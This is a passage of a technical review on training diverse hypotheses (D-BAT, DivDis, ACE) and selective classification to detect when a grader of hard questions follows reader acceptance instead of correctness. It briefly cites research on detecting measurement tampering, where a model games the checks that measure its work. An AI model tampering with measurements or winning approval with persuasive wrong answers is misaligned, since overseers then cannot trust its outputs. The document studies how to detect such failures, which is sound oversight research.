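Confining disagreement to the right cases helps, but it doesn't guarantee that any hypothesis is the intended one. Suppose every hypothesis gives the correct verdict on the grader's 80 shared questions. A Hadamard code for the other 20 gives 39 hypotheses that differ from one another on at least ten of them. One is reader acceptance, which is wrong on all 20, and the other 38 are each right on ten. The best hypothesis scores 90% overall, which is better than reader acceptance but no better than guessing on the 20 questions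 that matter.

The proposition shows only that such hypotheses exist, not that training finds them. Still, two hypotheses are often enough on the benchmarks. Benoit and colleagues conclude that the inductive bias of the network and its pretraining must be guiding the search, rather than disagreement alone.

### Learnable rules that are still wrong

Benoit and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well the hypotheses suit the networks that produced them. They labeled images with a hypothesis's answers, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts, and measured how often the two agreed on other images. A high rate of agreement, or *agreement score*, means that the network can learn the hypothesis consistently. A hypothesis with random answers on the target cases should score low, because those answers give the network no pattern to learn.

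The table gives results for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. "Pretrained" means that the network had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs.

| Hypothesis | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random answers on target cases | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, not pretrained | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, not pretrained | 0.91 | 28.9% |
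| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

All four trained hypotheses were at least as easy to learn as the intended rule, so they were not arbitrary lists of answers. Without pretraining, however, they were the wrong rules. Pretraining raised accuracy by 34 points for D-BAT and 52 for DivDis but hardly changed the agreement scores.

A similar test on CIFAR-10 photographs had the same result. The task was to separate five kinds of object from five others, and in the source data another labeling was completely correlated with the intended one. Without pretraining, D-BAT reached 60.1% accuracy and DivDis 57.3%, although the unlabeled images had a mix rate of 0.5, which suits DivDis. Their agreement scores (0.82 and 0.81) were close to the intended rule's 0.83. Two other types of network also found learnable hypotheses with accuracies between 56% and 60%.

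### How much depends on the network

Benoit and colleagues then ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The next table shows worst-group accuracy for six of them on the version of Waterbirds with complete correlation. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and MoCo-v2, masked autoencoding and DINO are methods for pretraining on unlabeled images. The D-BAT figures are for the second model, and the DivDis figures are for the better head.

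| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1% | 57.1% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16, masked autoencoding | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

D-BAT did about 11 points worse with the second-best network than with the best, and DivDis about 21 points worse. Accuracy under ordinary training didn't reliably predict which network would work. The transformer pretrained with ImageNet labels did slightly better than the equivalent ResNet-50 under ordinary training but 48 points worse with DivDis. ImageNet accuracy was no better a predictor. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy, which was pretrained with masked autoencoding, trailed the best network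 here by at least 12 points.

The best network also differed between datasets. On Office-Home, the images of everyday objects in four visual styles, the transformer pretrained with ImageNet labels won by 17 points with D-BAT and 15 with DivDis. Those gaps have less to do with finding alternative rules, because that transformer already reached 75.9% with ordinary training. D-BAT raised this to 79.2%, and DivDis lowered it to 70.7%.

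D-BAT and DivDis both performed best on Waterbirds with the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 used in their original papers. A developer with a new task would have no earlier choice of network to start from, and would need labeled hard cases to compare ten networks fairly.

### Why more hypotheses did not help

Training more than two hypotheses brought little or no improvement in tests by Benoit and colleagues. They trained up to five with each method's second-best network, to see whether this would close the gap to the best network. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's best hypothesis stayed at 57.1%, because the third, fourth and fifth each reached only about 45%. DivDis moved between 48.4% and 51.7%, well within its variation across seeds. On Office-Home, D-BAT gained less than a point and DivDis lost almost three.

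DivDis's best hypothesis on Waterbirds was less accurate with 64 heads than with a few. Benoit and colleagues suspect an optimization problem, because the similarity penalty is averaged over all pairs of heads and training doesn't seem to reduce it well when there are more than about eight heads. They suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead. They did not try D-BAT with 64 models because it would take too much compute.

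Extra hypotheses can still help. In the four-tile images, which have four features to find, DivDis did better on the house number with four heads than with two. Waterbirds was built around two features, so a third hypothesis has no obvious feature left to learn. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) also reports little effect from adding heads, but on a different task, recognizing unfamiliar satellite images. Going from two disagreeing heads to seven changed the error rate by at most about three percentage points, while the standard deviations were mostly between three and five.

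### Unlabeled data can reverse the ranking of networks

The network and the unlabeled data have to be chosen together. Benoit and colleagues showed this with D-BAT on the CIFAR-10 task, using a plain fully connected network and ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For each network, they found an alternative labeling of the images that that network learned more easily than the intended one. They then built a source dataset of about 12,000 images on which both alternatives agreed with the intended labeling.

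They also built two sets of about 24,000 unlabeled images. In one, the plain network's preferred labeling was wrong on every image and ResNet-18's was wrong on half. In the other, the error rates were swapped. The source data stayed the same.

| Favorite labeling that is wrong on every unlabeled image | Plain network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The plain network's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

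D-BAT's first model learns the labeling its network is biased toward, and the second is trained to disagree with the first on the unlabeled images. If the first model is wrong on all of these images, disagreeing on every one gives the right answers. But if the first is wrong on only half, a second model that disagrees on every image will be wrong on the other half.

The reversal was constructed deliberately, which required the true labels and advance knowledge of each network's preferences. The test images also came from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones, so changing the unlabeled images also changed the test. The reversal was weaker when a vision transformer replaced the plain network. The transformer beat ResNet-18 76.4% to 58.1% on one set and lost 68.1% to 79.0% on the other. The experiment doesn't measure how often such reversals occur naturally, but it shows that success with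 one pool of unlabeled cases is weak evidence of success with another.

The grader's developers face the same problem, because whether the second hypothesis learns correctness depends on what the first one learned. With a different pretrained model, the first hypothesis might have learned answer length or confident wording instead of reader acceptance.

### When hypotheses use difficulty as a cue

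Daniels and colleagues call disagreement "artificial" when it falls on cases where the underlying rules agree. The simplest way for a second hypothesis to produce it is to copy the first hypothesis's answers on the easy source questions and reverse them on the hard target questions. D-BAT rewards this when the target questions are easy to recognize. DivDis penalizes total opposition, so the second hypothesis would instead need a cue that marks about half of the hard questions, and would reverse the answers only on those. Mathematical notation could be that cue if it appeared in half of the hard questions and none of the easy ones, and was unrelated to the first hypothesis's answers.

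Most benchmarks make this trick difficult because their target data include cases much like the labeled ones. Lee and colleagues formally assume that the source and target data mix the same kinds of case in different proportions. For example, the unlabeled Waterbirds images include waterbirds on water. A head that reversed its answers on those would also tend to misclassify the labeled waterbirds on water, and training penalizes those errors.

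If all the target cases shift in difficulty, this restraint disappears, because the 80 hard questions on which correctness and reader acceptance agree look as new as the 20 on which they differ. Daniels and colleagues raise this risk for their experiment on measurement tampering, but they don't report how much of the disagreement in that experiment was artificial.

When a benchmark has a mix rate of 1, the shortcut is wrong on every target case. A hypothesis that detects target cases and reverses the shortcut's answer therefore gets a perfect score on test cases from the same pool, without having learned the intended rule. Including test cases where the shortcut and the intended rule agree would reveal the flaw.

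ACE's selective disagreement reduces the incentive because it requires the heads to disagree on only some of the hard questions. However, it does not penalize further disagreement. With a bound of 0.1, a head that reverses its verdict on all 100 questions has the same loss as one that does so on only the ten selected. So if hardness is the easiest cue to learn, nothing in the loss limits the reversals to ten.

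Daniels and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, a remedy from *domain adaptation*, the study of how to transfer a model between kinds of data. The remedy penalizes the network when its internal representations of source and target cases differ. If those representations don't distinguish hard questions from easy ones, the heads can't use hardness as a cue.

Taking this to its limit would remove the useful disagreement too. If the shared layers produced exactly the same distribution of representations for easy and hard questions, heads that agreed on every easy question would also agree on every hard one. The heads receive only these representations, and no hard question would have one that the easy questions lack. If each head were wrong on 1% of easy questions, two heads could disagree on at most 2% of hard ones. But correctness and reader acceptance differ on 20% of hard questions,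 so no pair of heads could represent both rules.

Pagliardini and colleagues make a related objection using the example of a crested crane and a porcupine, whose quills resemble the crane's crest. A model that classifies both as cranes treats the two domains alike but is wrong about the porcupine. Matching therefore has to be partial, strong enough to hide the general look of a hard question but weak enough to preserve the unusual combination of a wrong answer and a persuasive argument. It is not clear how to choose the right strength without labels.

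On the Camelyon17 tumor images, two established matching methods, DANN and CORAL, scored 68.4% and 77.9%, while DivDis scored 90.4%. But DANN and CORAL each trained a single hypothesis, so the available comparison doesn't show how matching would affect an ensemble.

### Is the intended rule among the simplest few?

The counting argument treats all 2^*n* lists of answers as equally likely to matter, but training favors simple rules. For the ensemble to include the intended rule, that rule may only need to be among the simplest few that fit the training data. As Lee and colleagues point out, if the heads have to differ, only one can represent the simplest rule. The others must represent more complex rules, and the intended rule may be the next simplest.

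Daniels and colleagues give a version of this argument based on clusters. ACE trains its heads to be confident on the cases it selects, which pushes their decision boundaries away from those cases and into regions with little data. If human concepts also have their boundaries in such regions, the search space is far smaller. To support this assumption, they appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because of how the world is structured.

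Their clustered version of the square shows how much this could help. The points form four tight groups, two of them labeled. If a boundary never cuts through a group, there are only four ways to label the two unlabeled groups, however many points they contain. Two of these labelings are the horizontal and vertical rules. The others put both unlabeled groups in the same class, so a pair of heads that has to disagree in both directions must learn the horizontal and vertical rules.

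The successes on composite images, Waterbirds and CelebA are consistent with this reply, but those tasks favor it. Researchers built or selected them around two features that people can name, which ensured that the intended rule was a prominent alternative. The agreement scores count against the reply when the network is not pretrained. On Waterbirds, D-BAT and DivDis found incorrect rules that a ResNet-50 learned more consistently than the intended one. Benoit and colleagues also cite work by Atanov and colleagues, who searched CIFAR-10 for labelings that networks learn well and found many that match no human category.

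This evidence is indirect, because the agreement score measures consistency rather than simplicity. But it does suggest that there are too many easily learned rules for the reply to work.

A grader that already approves what readers accept needs only one easy condition to reverse its verdict on long questions. Judging whether a long proof is correct may take much more computation. A preference for simplicity would then favor this artificial disagreement over the intended rule.

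### What larger pretrained models might change

How simple a hypothesis is for a model depends on what the model already represents. A network trained from scratch has to learn a concept of correctness, whereas a large pretrained model may already have one that a new head could read off. The 52-point gain on Waterbirds from pretraining is the best evidence here that this can happen, though that evidence is limited to birds.

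Results with more recent vision models still depend on the choice of pretraining. In one experiment, *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on a single image per class, chosen from data with misleading backgrounds. When the images were chosen at random from Spawrious, a benchmark for background shortcuts, the classifier using DINO-v2 scored 68.1%, and those using three other pretrained models scored between 31.8% and 46.2%. On Waterbirds, DINO-v2 had the lowest average of the four at 57.1%, and CLIP had the highest at 71.9%, though results varied a lot between runs. The experiment involved no diversification, but it fits the earlier finding that the best network for one dataset may not be the best for another.

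Another approach is to change the inductive bias directly. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) adds a stage between pretraining and training on the task. It first computes a representation of each object without its background, then trains a second model to produce the same representation when the object appears against many random backgrounds. The paper claims that the resulting model resists relying on the background even when it matches the label perfectly, without needing a second hypothesis. But someone must already know that the background is the shortcut and be able to separate it from the object. Nobody can separate an answer's persuasiveness from the rest of the answer in this way.

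For developers who don't know the shortcut, Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining, which might bring in rules that one network would never favor. An experiment with language models suggests the gain could be small. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) asked 16 models from ten families to describe psychotherapy cases and measured how many distinct readings they produced. The average was 1.69, compared with 1.43 from running a single model repeatedly. These models weren't trained to disagree, and the cases had no single correct reading, so a trained ensemble of graders could do better.

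Direct tests of diversification on language models have used small models. Daniels and colleagues tested BERT on sentence pairs, and models with 350 million and one billion parameters on measurement tampering. No one appears to have tested whether correctness would be one of the first rules found by the heads of a much larger model.

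## When does agreement prove an answer correct?

Two heads can agree on an answer and both be wrong if neither has learned the intended rule. Agreement proves an answer correct only when every rule that could be the intended one gives that answer. The *version space* is the set of all rules in a given class that fit every labeled case. Its *region of disagreement* contains the items on which at least two of those rules give different answers.

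Suppose that the class contains the intended rule and that every source label is correct. Any answer on which the whole version space agrees is then correct, for the following reason:

1. The source labels are the intended rule's own answers, so the intended rule fits all of them.
2. It therefore belongs to the version space.
3. If every rule in the version space gives the same answer to a new item, the intended rule gives that answer too.

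This argument does not depend on where the new item comes from. The item could be much harder than any source case, or an adversary could have written it.

In *selective classification*, a learner may abstain on some items. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a learner that answers only when all the rules in the version space agree. The paper proves that no other learner can answer more items without risking an error. If a learner answers an item on which the rules disagree, some rule that fits all the labels gives the opposite answer, and that rule could be the intended one.

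### An example with one feature

Suppose each item is a single number. Every number from 0 to 3 is labeled 0, every number from 7 to 10 is labeled 1, and no other numbers are labeled. A threshold rule outputs 1 at or above some cutoff and 0 below it. An interval rule outputs 1 between two endpoints and 0 everywhere else. The table shows what the version space implies about three new items.

| Class of rules | Item at −2 | Item at 5 | Item at 12 |
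|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 0 | Disputed | 1 |
| Thresholds and intervals | 0 | Disputed | Disputed |
| All functions | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

Every threshold that fits the labels has its cutoff between 3 and 7, so they all output 1 at 12. If the class also includes intervals, one that ends at 11 fits the labels too, but it outputs 0 at 12. If any function is allowed, the labels determine the output only at the labeled numbers.

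A richer class therefore flags more items, while a poorer one may not contain the intended rule. If that rule is the interval from 5 to 11, the correct answer at 12 is 0, but all the thresholds give 1. The labels can show that a class is too poor only when no rule in it fits them, and here the thresholds fit them perfectly.

A single wrong label can also break the guarantee by removing the intended rule from the version space. Suppose the intended rule is a threshold at 5, and the source data contain a correct 0 at 2, a correct 1 at 8 and a mistaken 0 at 6. Every threshold that fits these labels lies above 6, so they all output 0 at 5.5, where the correct answer is 1.

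*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extends the theory to cases where no rule in the class is perfect. Under a technical condition on the errors, a learner that may abstain can perform as well as the best rule in the class. But the best rule may be wrong, so agreement no longer proves that an answer is correct. The learner's strategy is also hard to compute exactly.

### How often the learner answers

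A learner that abstains on everything never makes a mistake, so the guarantee is useful only if the learner answers fairly often. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a bound for classes with a finite number of rules, |F|. If the learner has *m* source labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ it answers at least this share of new items:

1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

To see why, take any set of rules that disagree on more than a fraction ε of items. The whole set can lie in the version space only if none of the *m* source cases falls where its rules disagree, and the probability of that is at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| such sets, so adding up their probabilities gives the bound.

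With 100 rules, 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the learner answers at least 92.8% of new items. Under the same conditions, a learner that picks any fitting rule and always answers is wrong on at most 0.8%. Avoiding all errors can mean abstaining on about 7% of items to prevent mistakes on fewer than 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that, up to a constant factor, no better bound on abstention is possible for finite classes in general.

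When the class of possible rules is infinite, the learner may never answer at all. In one example, the items lie on two arcs that bulge toward each other, and the intended rule is a straight line between them. No matter how many points are labeled, for almost any new point there is a line that fits all the labels but separates that point from the labeled points on its arc, so the rules disagree and the learner can't answer. But if the items come from a mixture of a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters, the share of items the learner can answer using linear rules approaches 100% as the number of labels grows.

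All these results on how often the learner answers assume that new items come from the same distribution as the source cases, but the proof of correctness doesn't. In the one-feature example with thresholds, the learner answers every new item if they all fall in the labeled ranges and none if they all fall between 3 and 7, and it makes no mistakes in either case. The grader's developers therefore can't tell from easy labels how many of their 100 hard questions such a learner would answer.

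### Learning to say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) drops the assumption about the distribution. In its KWIK framework, an adversary chooses the intended rule from a known class and then picks the items one at a time. For each item, the learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it receives the label. The aim is to limit the number of "I don't know" responses.

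For a finite class F with noiseless labels, the learner can track the version space, which is the set of rules consistent with every label so far, and output "I don't know" whenever those rules disagree. The label it then receives eliminates at least one rule, so this happens at most |F| − 1 times. In one example, a bar has one customer who starts fights and another who prevents them, and the learner must predict whether a given group will fight. With ten customers, there are 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner needs at most 89 labels, although there are 1,024 possible groups.

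The method can also work for some infinite classes. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of three inputs, and the learner has seen that (1, 1, 1) gives 3 and (1, 0, 0) gives 1. Subtracting the second from the first shows that (0, 1, 1) must give 2. But (0, 0, 1) is not a combination of the inputs seen so far, so its output could be anything. With *d* inputs and no noise, the learner outputs "I don't know" at most *d* times. The linear ensembles in Young's analysis also have zero variance on any input that combines training inputs, because such an input has no part in an untrained direction.

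Never being wrong can require a great many labels. One example is learning a rule that answers "yes" only when every variable on some list is true. With *n* variables, a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most *n* + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). For thresholds on the number line, that number may have no limit, because an adversary can keep asking about points in the gap between the labeled 0s and 1s, and each label only shrinks the gap.

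### Abstaining on arbitrary target data

Learning such classes becomes possible if the learner sees a batch of unlabeled target cases before it answers and may make a few mistakes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove this for source and target distributions that can differ in any way, as long as the same rule determines the answers in both. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

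1. Find a rule *h* in the class that fits the source labels.
2. Search the class for another rule that fits all the source labels and contradicts *h* on as many target cases as possible.
3. If it contradicts *h* on more than a share ε of target cases, abstain wherever the two disagree, and search again among the remaining cases.
4. Otherwise stop, and answer the remaining cases with *h*.

D-BAT looks for a second hypothesis in a similar way, but Rejectron searches a fixed class exactly and abstains where the hypotheses disagree. In the one-feature example with thresholds and intervals, *h* might be the threshold at 5. The interval from 7 to 10 disagrees with *h* between 5 and 7 and above 10, so the learner abstains there. A threshold just above 3 then makes the learner abstain between 3 and 5 as well. But if very few target cases lie in a disputed region, the search may stop early, and the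 learner will use *h* to answer them.

The limit on errors follows from the stopping rule. The intended rule fits all the source labels, so it is a candidate in every search. If *h* disagreed with the intended rule on more than a fraction ε of the remaining target cases, the search would have continued.

For *n* labeled source cases and *n* unlabeled target cases, let

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

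Here *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of items to which its rules can give every possible pattern of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner wrongly answers at most a fraction 2ε\* of new target cases and abstains on at most a fraction ε\* of new source cases. For thresholds and intervals, *d* is 2. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 cases of each kind, the limits are then 26% wrong answers and 13% abstentions. With a million of each, they are 3.1% and 1.5%. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes, the error and abstention rates must add up to at least the order of √(d/n).

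The second limit covers source cases because no useful limit on target cases is possible in general. The abstention rate on target cases can exceed the rate on source cases by up to the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If hard questions look nothing like easy ones, a learner could satisfy the guarantee and still abstain on all 100 of the grader's hard questions.

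The theorem also assumes noiseless labels. If the best available rule is wrong on a share η of cases, the lowest combined rate of errors and abstentions that a learner can guarantee is on the order of √η. If η is 1%, that combined rate could be something like 10%.

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) examines how much computation this kind of guarantee requires. Rejectron needs a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any dataset, which can be computationally very hard. The paper's alternative, Slice-and-Dice, trains classifiers to separate target cases from source cases and abstains on clear target cases. It needs only a learner that can handle noise in one direction, such as 0s mislabeled as 1s but not the reverse.

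The "slice" in its name refers to splitting the cases by the first classifier's answers before looking for differences between source and target. Kalai and Kanade show why the split is needed with straight lines through the origin. Suppose the source data contain two opposite points, east and west, and the target data also contain north and south. The source labels don't determine the labels of north and south, so the learner must abstain on them. But no line through the origin separates east and west from north and south. After the split, each half contains one source direction and one new direction, which a line can separate. Three years later, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gave the first complete algorithms for classes such as linear rules that remain efficient as the number of dimensions grows.

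### Restricting rules to a few features

In the one-feature example, we settled the item at 12 by assuming that the rule was a threshold. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study a restriction that can apply to many tasks. They allow only rules that use at most *k* of the *n* available features, which they call *k-sparse* rules.

Their main theorem assumes that the intended rule is itself *k*-sparse. Given enough source labels, with high probability every *k*-sparse rule that fits them is wrong on at most a share ε of target cases, provided that one condition holds. The features used by the fitted rule or by the intended rule must have the same joint distribution in the source and target data. All other features can change in any way. The number of labels needed is proportional to

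((D + k log n) / ε) × log(1/(δε)),

where *D* is the VC dimension of rules on *k* features and 1 − δ is the required probability. The number of available features enters only through its logarithm. If two fitted rules both meet the condition, they can disagree on at most 2ε of the target cases.

The joint distribution has to cover the features used by the fitted rule as well as those used by the intended rule. Suppose the intended rule copies one bit, and a second bit is always 0 in the source data. A rule that answers 1 only when exactly one of the bits is 1 fits every source label. If the second bit is always 1 in the target data, this rule is always wrong there. Setting *k* = 1 excludes the rule because it uses both bits.

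The same restriction would exclude the artificial disagreement that worried Daniels and colleagues, because a rule that reverses reader acceptance only on long questions uses two features. If the class includes this rule and all the hard questions are long, the version space contains rules that disagree on every hard question. If the class allows only one feature, and only correctness and reader acceptance fit the easy labels, the rules disagree only on the 20 questions where these features differ, and their shared answers to the other 80 are correct.

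But the sparsity theorem does not make reader acceptance a safe rule. Its condition fails because the joint distribution of correctness and reader acceptance changes between easy and hard questions. Restricting hypotheses to single features also requires correctness to be available as a feature, and for a grader that reads raw text, computing that feature is most of the task.

Aaronson and colleagues illustrate the benefit of sparsity with census data. They trained linear models to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested them in Texas. Accuracy in Texas peaked at 86.8% for a model using about 102 of 711 input columns and fell to 77.3% for one using about 702. On held-out Californians, the same two models scored 87.5% and 87.6%. This result is an association, not a test of the theorem, because the researchers measured shifts in individual columns and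 did not know which columns the intended rule uses. The denser models also had weaker penalties on large weights, which could explain part of the decline.

### Why a few trained networks do not inherit the guarantee

Suppose the intended rule in the one-feature example is again the interval from 5 to 11, and two trained networks have learned thresholds at 4 and 6. Both fit every source label. They disagree between 4 and 6, but both answer 1 at 12, which is wrong. The full version space also contains the intended rule, which answers 0 at 12, so disagreement within it would have flagged this item. Adding more networks that have learned thresholds would not change the answer.

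Training for disagreement does not necessarily help. If a fifth of the target cases lie between 4 and 6, the two thresholds already satisfy ACE with a total bound of 0.1. The loss then doesn't push either network to change its answer at 12. D-BAT would reward a second network for changing its answer there, but training might still not find a rule that does so.

Agreement within a small ensemble can sometimes guarantee agreement across the whole version space. On the number line, the two extreme rules are enough. One answers 1 only from 7 to 10, and the other answers 1 everywhere above 3. If they agree on an item, every threshold or interval that fits the labels gives the same answer. Kalai and Kanade describe a more general version, in which one classifier never wrongly answers "yes" and the other never wrongly answers "no", so any answer they share must be correct. The grader would need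 one head that never approves a wrong answer and another that never rejects a right one. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE do not train heads to meet these requirements, and easy labels can't confirm that a head would meet its requirement on hard questions.

One can also check a single item without listing the version space. El-Yaniv and Wiener add the item to the source data with the label 1 and look for a rule that fits, then do the same with the label 0. The item is disputed if and only if both attempts succeed. Fast exact tests exist for linear rules.

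A large network would probably succeed at both attempts on almost every hard question, since it can usually fit one more label of either kind. The developers would then have to abstain on nearly all 100 questions. The bound for Rejectron is also uninformative for a large network. A network that can give the 100 questions any pattern of verdicts has a VC dimension of at least 100, and with 10,000 cases of each kind the limit on wrong answers is already above 100%. A smaller network might fail to fit one of the two labels, but this would not prove the other label correct, because gradient descent does not search all possible weights and can miss a rule that fits.

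## How well does disagreement pick out wrong answers in experiments?

A handful of trained hypotheses covers only part of the version space, so their agreement proves nothing by itself. It can still be evidence, and experiments can measure how good that evidence is. But papers use disagreement to look for three different things:

- items unlike the training data;
- items that the labels leave open;
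- items that the chosen model gets wrong.

A hard question in unfamiliar notation is unlike the training data, but judging it by correctness or by reader acceptance may lead to the same verdict. If the developers happen to choose a grader that follows correctness, it can be right on all 20 questions that the labels leave open and still get others wrong because they are too hard for it.

### Counting hits and misses

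Suppose instead that the chosen grader follows reader acceptance and gets 20 of the 100 hard questions wrong. The developers train other hypotheses and flag every question where any of them disagrees with the chosen grader.

| | Chosen grader wrong | Chosen grader right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Agreed | 4 | 71 | 75 |

The flags catch 16 of the 20 errors, so their *recall* is 80%. Their *precision*, the share of flagged verdicts that are wrong, is 16/25, or 64%. Of the 75 agreed verdicts, four (5.3%) are still wrong. Flagging 25 questions at random would catch five errors on average and leave 20% of the unflagged verdicts wrong.

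Developers can measure precision by having experts check the 25 disputed questions. To measure recall or the error rate among agreed verdicts (5.3% in this example), they also need labels for a fair number of agreed questions. Suppose that all the hypotheses make the same mistake on six more questions. The ensemble still flags the same 25 questions, and 16 of the flags are still justified. But the chosen grader now makes 26 errors, so recall drops to 62%, and ten of the 75 agreed verdicts (13.3%) are wrong. A small sample of labels may not be enough to find such errors. In the original example, a random check of 20 agreed verdicts would miss all four errors 28% of the time.

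Precision also depends on how often the grader is wrong. This ensemble flags 80% of the wrong verdicts and 11% of the right ones. At the same rates, if the grader were wrong only 5% of the time, 27% of the flags would be on wrong verdicts. AUROC doesn't depend on the error rate, so an ensemble with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

### Images from classes the model never learned

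Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether D-BAT ensembles are uncertain about unfamiliar images. An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities can be uncertain even when every member is confident. If one model gives "zero" a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01, the average is 0.5.

Pagliardini and colleagues first trained pairs of small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using the digits 2 to 9 as unlabeled data. They then made artificial images by computing *t* × one + (1 − *t*) × zero, with *t* between −1 and 2. An ideal ensemble would be certain near *t* = 0 and *t* = 1, where the image is a real digit, and uncertain elsewhere. Over 20 seeds, ordinary pairs and D-BAT pairs both averaged about 99% accuracy on real digits. Ordinary pairs were uncertain about the artificial images only near the point where their answer switched from zero to one. D-BAT pairs were,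 on average, also uncertain far from that point, but individual pairs varied a lot. The researchers attribute this variation to the many ways two models can differ and to the fact that training didn't target these images.

In the second test, ensembles of four networks learned five of the CIFAR-10 classes, and D-BAT used the other five as unlabeled data. The test images came from CIFAR-100, which shows other kinds of objects. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, as did MC-Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network and averages the results. Most of the D-BAT probabilities were below 0.7. D-BAT was almost as accurate on familiar classes (91.2%, against 92% for ordinary ensembles). But the probability comparison covers only unfamiliar images, so it doesn't show how many familiar ones would also fall below 0.7.

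Both experiments measure how well disagreement picks out novel inputs. In the second, every novel input also gets a wrong answer, because the right class isn't among the available answers. But on the grader's hard questions, the correct verdict is always one of its two options, "right" or "wrong", and the grader already picks it 80% of the time.

Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, deal with the false alarms directly. Their setting is a hospital that collects unlabeled X-rays each week, some of which may show a new disease. The ensemble should disagree on the new disease and agree on the known ones, although the X-rays arrive mixed together. Their method, ERD, works as follows:

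1. Start from a classifier that already works on the known classes.
2. Pick one known class and give that label to every unlabeled image.
3. Continue training on the real labels and these artificial labels together.
4. Stop when accuracy on held-out labeled images is highest.
5. Repeat with a different class for each ensemble member.
6. Flag an image if the members' probabilities differ enough on average.

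The stopping point in step 4 keeps the members from disagreeing on familiar images. Suppose there are five equally common known classes and one member is trained to label every unlabeled image "class 2". That label is wrong for four-fifths of the familiar images and conflicts with the real labels of similar images. Networks tend to fit such conflicting labels late in training. Images of a new class have no similar labeled images, so the network fits the artificial label on them early. In an experiment with house numbers, the network learned the artificial labels on the new digits first. Accuracy on held-out familiar images began to fall after seven epochs, as the network started to learn the wrong labels too.

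Țifrea and colleagues prove that a two-layer network trained on tightly clustered data can be stopped at a time when it fits all the real labels and the artificial labels on new classes, but not the wrong artificial labels on familiar images. The proof requires that the clusters have similar sizes, that each contain a single class, and that only a limited share of each have wrong labels. The experiments used less restrictive conditions and fewer images of new classes than the proof does.

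The next table shows results when half of a dataset's classes were new. The first number is the AUROC for telling new classes from familiar ones. The number in brackets is the share of familiar images that are not flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of the new ones. The middle column is a single classifier that Țifrea and colleagues trained to tell labeled images from unlabeled ones.

| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble | Labeled against unlabeled | ERD |
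|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 (69%) | 0.81 (40%) | 0.95 (73%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 (39%) | 0.85 (43%) | 0.89 (57%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 (35%) | 0.66 (13%) | 0.81 (41%) |

ERD used three networks, while the ordinary ensemble used five. On a set of medical images, ERD reached an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. On house numbers, a method that was given the true share of new images scored 0.96, slightly better than ERD.

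Half of the test images belonged to new classes. In use, new classes would often be rarer, so a smaller share of flags would be correct. At the threshold that catches 95% of new images on CIFAR-10, ERD also flags 43% of familiar images, so about 69% of the images it flags are new. If only 5% of the images were new and these rates stayed the same, about 10% of the flagged images would be new.

ERD would train one member to label all the hard answers right and another to label them all wrong. This could fail on the grader in two ways. If hard questions look clearly different from easy ones, both members can learn their labels before training stops. They would then disagree on all 100 questions, although the grader is wrong on only 20. But if the network represents a persuasive wrong answer much like the persuasive right answers in the source data, the label "wrong" conflicts with the labels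 on those answers. Early stopping would then prevent the network from learning it, and both members would label the wrong answer right.

### Testing a whole sample for harmful change

In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) present the Detectron, a test for whether a model is receiving a new kind of data on which it can no longer be trusted. The test gives one answer for a whole sample of data. It adapts Rejectron, an algorithm by Goldwasser and colleagues that can abstain from predicting, to ordinary neural networks and decision trees.

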